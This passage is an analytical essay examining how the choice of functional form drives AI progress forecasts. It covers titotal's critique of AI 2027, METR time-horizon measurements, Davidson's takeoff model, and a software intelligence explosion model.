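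Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that an AI able to keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes can finish software tasks of any length, provided the results are easy to check. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake every ten hours. If it fixes half of them, its horizon at 50 per cent success is about 14 hours. Fixing 90 per cent raises the horizon to 69 hours, and fixing 99 per cent raises it to 693. This explains how horizons could become very long, and why an infinite one need not mean unlimited intelligence. But each doubling of the horizon requires halving the share of mistakes that the AI fails to fix. If that share halves every four months, the horizon grows exponentially, so a claim of faster-than-exponential growth still needs evidence that later halvings come faster.

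Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They conceded that their choice of super-exponential function was fairly arbitrary. They also argued that raising the horizon from 100 to 1,000 years should be much easier than raising it from one day to ten. titotal asked what would cause such rapid growth. On the original curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much. AI's help with research can't explain the rise either, because the model counts that separately. This is a strong objection to the steepest part of the curve, though the forecast uses the curve only up to 20,000 hours.

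### Other curves through the same points

titotal then fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One had doublings that shortened by 8.4 per cent, and in the other the exponent was a quadratic function of time. The difference in fit was negligible, but the first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. He also drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust, and read off when each would reach the two targets.

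| Curve | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shorten by 20 per cent | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s shortening doublings, with AI helping research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Exponent quadratic in time | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2019–25 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

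He didn't endorse any of these curves or consider them equally likely. But none of the differences between them comes from ordinary statistical error around a single trend.

The forecast in the second row is earlier than the first table implies because the simulation also speeds up research as AI improves, which makes even the "exponential" option super-exponential. titotal tested the speed-up by running it backwards, and found that it implied AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. The forecasters had set the starting value to match that estimate but had not checked what the equation implied for earlier years, so the discrepancy was easy to miss.

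Lifland and Jurkovic's second, preferred method began by estimating when AI would score 1.5, about the level of the best human, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had already nearly levelled off and would never reach 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic rejected that fit because known solutions already scored 1.0, twice the fitted ceiling. They were right to use this outside knowledge. However, their simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach 1.5, so the logistic curve affected the result only by informing those estimates.

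Some readers thought titotal's standard was too strict. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a curve has to match past data, and finds that titotal goes too far in several places. Another forecaster praises the critique in *The practical value of flawed models*, and recalls setting the probability of the super-exponential trend to about zero when trying out the code. One reader defended the forecast in the comments on titotal's post as a check that the story didn't conflict with known trends. Another commenter replied that this would be a weak check if one can find a trend to fit almost any story.

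### How the authors' own forecast moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his median date for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months, the most of any change. Letting the super-exponential trend begin later in some simulations added five months, and drawing the 10 per cent reduction from a range instead of fixing it added one. So changing the equations moved the forecast much more than adding uncertainty about α did.

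With median inputs, the successor model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, while the old model had predicted 2027 or 2028. The team attributes most of the difference to a change in how it models AI's contribution to research before full automation, and says this change affected its views more than the new data did.

The new model still extrapolates METR's horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding. It also adds "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. After full automation, progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, AI advances from automated research to superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows until more computing power arrives. The model therefore allows for different kinds of growth after automation,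 which is an improvement on assuming an explosion.

The team kept a super-exponential trend for horizons as the default, though users can choose another. It reasons that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime. The objection is correct. A 40-year working life is 80,000 hours, and an exponential trend that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months reaches that length in less than seven years.

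### What METR's measurements can distinguish

Newer measurements are strong evidence against the fastest curves but can't distinguish between most of the others. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was twice as long, so a forecaster's choice of starting year can double the predicted pace.

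The repeated figure of 3.5 months seems to be only weak evidence for a faster exponential over shortening doublings. If doublings had started at 3.5 months and shortened by 10 per cent each time, horizons would have grown sevenfold in nine months instead of sixfold. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty of a single horizon, which is often a factor of two in either direction according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

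The 80 per cent horizon gives a more direct test of *AI 2027*. In March 2026, about a year after the forecast's starting point, the best-performing model in METR's tests was Claude Opus 4.6, with an 80 per cent horizon of a little over an hour. The forecast's three trends predict 84, 95 and 115 minutes after a year if AI does not help with research. According to METR's note, other reasonable ways of fitting the results could double its estimate, so none of the three is clearly wrong. The curves that reached 250 hours by mid-2026 are much harder to reconcile with the measurement, because they would have needed nearly eight doublings in about three months.

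METR's horizons themselves depend on an assumed functional form. METR gives an AI about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length t:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the curve became steeper. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled.

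METR compared many alternatives, including curves that make more room for failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. Across these, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. The choice of tasks matters as much, since excluding the publicly available ones reduces its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR had also corrected a mistake in March, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

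If every horizon is wrong by a factor of two, a forecast moves by one doubling time, which is only a few months. An error that affects mainly the newest models is more serious because it changes the estimated growth rate. For example, lowering the last measurement in the sixfold rise by 35 per cent would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to 4.6 and remove much of the apparent speed-up since 2024.

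*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together. It then compares a straight line on the logarithmic scale (an exponential in hours), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predict success and failure almost equally well. If the quadratic and the power law have equal weight and full automation of coding requires a horizon of 125 years, the expected date is June 2030 or April 2031, depending on the definition of 80 per cent success. The straight line adds about 1.7 years, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches the 125-year horizon.

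### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff doesn't use benchmark trends. It starts from the computing power needed to train an AI that can do all the cognitive work people are paid for, and asks how quickly hardware, software and investment will supply it. In outline, its main equations are

effective compute = hardware × software

d(software)/dt = δ × (research effort)^λ × (software)^(1−β)

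share of tasks automated = F(effective compute of the largest training run)

The equations for hardware and software are both versions of Jones's idea production function. F turns computing power into automation. The equations form a loop because automated tasks add to research effort. Investment also surges once AI can do about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up".

Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10^36 operations of effective compute and that automating 20 per cent of tasks needs a ten-thousandth of that. With these inputs, the model predicted full automation by 2040, about three and a half years after the 20 per cent mark. AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating only the inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier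 than the original forecast.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, which accompanied the report, a reviewer praises the work but warns that its assumptions about functional form "could just be completely off". The reviewer compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers.

The reviewer also proposes an alternative to the first equation. Multiplying hardware by software assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. But published measurements of two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and the newer transformers, suggest that the saving grows with scale. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs computing power proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 1.18. The saving would therefore grow about 150-fold between training runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations.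 The reviewer estimates that with three such advances, the model could underestimate software progress by a factor of several million, though one architectural change is thin evidence for a general rule.

A later critic found a problem in F. Making full automation harder, while leaving the requirement for 20 per cent automation unchanged, made wake-up come sooner, even though nothing about the early tasks had become easier. This happened because the code calculated every threshold from the requirement for full automation and the ratio g between that and the requirement for 20 per cent. The threshold for 5 per cent automation was the full requirement divided by g^(9.5/7), so if the 20 per cent threshold stays the same, the 5 per cent threshold falls as g rises.

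| Share of tasks automated | Best guess | Full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50 per cent | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20 per cent | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10 per cent | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5 per cent | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

In the last column, automating the first 5 per cent of tasks takes about a twelfth as much computing power as before, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. The critic rewrote the code so that the lower thresholds were fixed fractions of the 20 per cent one, and this removed the effect. Nobody had data to show which version is right, but the original was a poor default for anyone who came to think that only the hardest tasks were harder than expected.

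The critic applied the same reasoning to one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if the difficulty of full automation stays the same. This is true in the model when only one input changes. In the real world, whatever slows the takeoff, such as a bottleneck that makes AI hard to deploy, might also change the other inputs and delay full automation. A modeller needs evidence about how the inputs are related to draw this conclusion.

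### Four lines of code and forty pages of inputs

Davidson took a simpler approach in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written with Tom Houlden. The paper estimates how much software would improve on a fixed stock of chips once AI can do all AI research. The calculation takes four lines of code. Its three main inputs are the initial speed-up from automating research, the return to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

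The paper treats one recent year of AI progress as roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. The table illustrates how long it would take to achieve software gains that would otherwise have taken several years, if automation initially made progress five times as fast and r, measured against cumulative research effort, stayed constant.

| Return to research r | Four years of progress takes | Ten years of progress takes |
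|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 years | thousands of years |
| 1 | 10 months | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6 months |

When r is 1.2, the assumed limit almost entirely determines the size of the explosion, because six more years of progress take only about another month. The limit hardly matters when r is 0.7, since software progress slows long before reaching it. Davidson considers an r below 1 quite plausible, and in that case expects the explosion to end early, perhaps after less than three years' worth of progress. He also thinks r could start above 1 and fall below it during the explosion.

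Letting r fall as progress accumulates changes the model's form, and it makes a large difference. If r starts at 1.2 as before but falls steadily to 0.6 over ten years' worth of progress, the first four years' worth take six months instead of five. All ten take more than six years instead of six months.

A reader commenting on the paper complained that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. The reader asked why better data could make learning up to 300 times as efficient, as the paper suggested, but not three million times. Estimates of the initial speed-up depended partly on guesses from five employees of AI companies. The reader worried most that people would mistake formal presentation for strong evidence.

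Davidson answered that the equations were simple and that the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. He thought a precise model made it easier for others to see how the assumptions led to the result and to replace any assumptions they disagreed with. He agreed that the limits were especially uncertain and that his range for them was probably too narrow. He added warnings to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from its description of what it would forecast. Another commenter argued that an elaborate calculation from poor inputs can be worse than an honest guess. Davidson replied that this applies to models with many interacting parts, where small errors can multiply, but not to his.

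The calculation is transparent, as Davidson says, but the reader is right that this doesn't make the inputs reliable. Both mostly discussed the numbers, although the equation's form needed as much defence. The equation is only four lines long, so it is easy to try a rising or falling r. This is an advantage over the 2023 model, where the odd behaviour of F was hard to see in the code. But readers won't think to vary r in this way if the paper presents its uncertainty only as ranges for the inputs.

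### What random draws leave out

All three forecasts use Monte Carlo simulation to represent uncertainty, which means the computer draws a value for each uncertain input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. Every draw uses the same equations unless the modeller varies those too. Roodman's estimate of a one in 10^69 chance that world output would never become infinite came from this kind of calculation. Even if Davidson's simulations had drawn the difficulty of full automation from a wider range, every draw would still have used the same F.

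Lifland has handled this partly by judgement. His model gave a median date of late 2030 for fully automated coding, but in his December 2025 forecast he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model's result, from the end of 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks better. Such an adjustment is sensible, but other people can't easily check its size, and a single shift in the median can't represent a trend that levels off.

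A more open method is to run rival forms side by side and report each result before combining them. The *AI 2027* simulation partly did this by including three trends. With Lifland's weights and no other uncertainty, the median time to a 20,000-hour horizon is 73 months. Raising the weight on shortening doubling times from 45 to 51 per cent would lower the median to 37 months. Instead giving a 15 per cent weight to a logistic curve with a low ceiling, and scaling down the other weights, would leave the median at 73 months but add a 15 per cent chance of never reaching the target. A reader who saw only the median would miss both the sensitivity to the weights and the possibility of a ceiling.

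Past data can help set the weights on the forms. One can fit each form to the measurements available at some earlier date, then give more weight to the forms that assigned a high probability to later measurements. Roodman did this for world output and found where his hyperbola went wrong. METR's cross-validation holds back groups of tasks instead of later models, so it tests the curve that relates success to task length, not the trend in AI progress over time.

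Davidson's reviewer suggested running the takeoff model from 2012 and checking its predictions for the next ten years. The reviewer conceded that this would be a lenient test, because Davidson had probably chosen some of the inputs with those years in mind. Freezing the equations and inputs now and publishing predictions for the next year or two would be a harder test. The reviewer also asked for the model's earliest surprising predictions, because they could be checked sooner than a date for full automation and would show whether the model deserved trust.

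Such tests take a long time to tell models apart, as the first year of the *AI 2027* forecast showed. Two simpler checks need no new data, and each exposed a problem that thousands of random draws had not. titotal ran an equation backwards and compared the result with what its authors believed about the past. Davidson's critic changed one input that should not have affected the early milestones.
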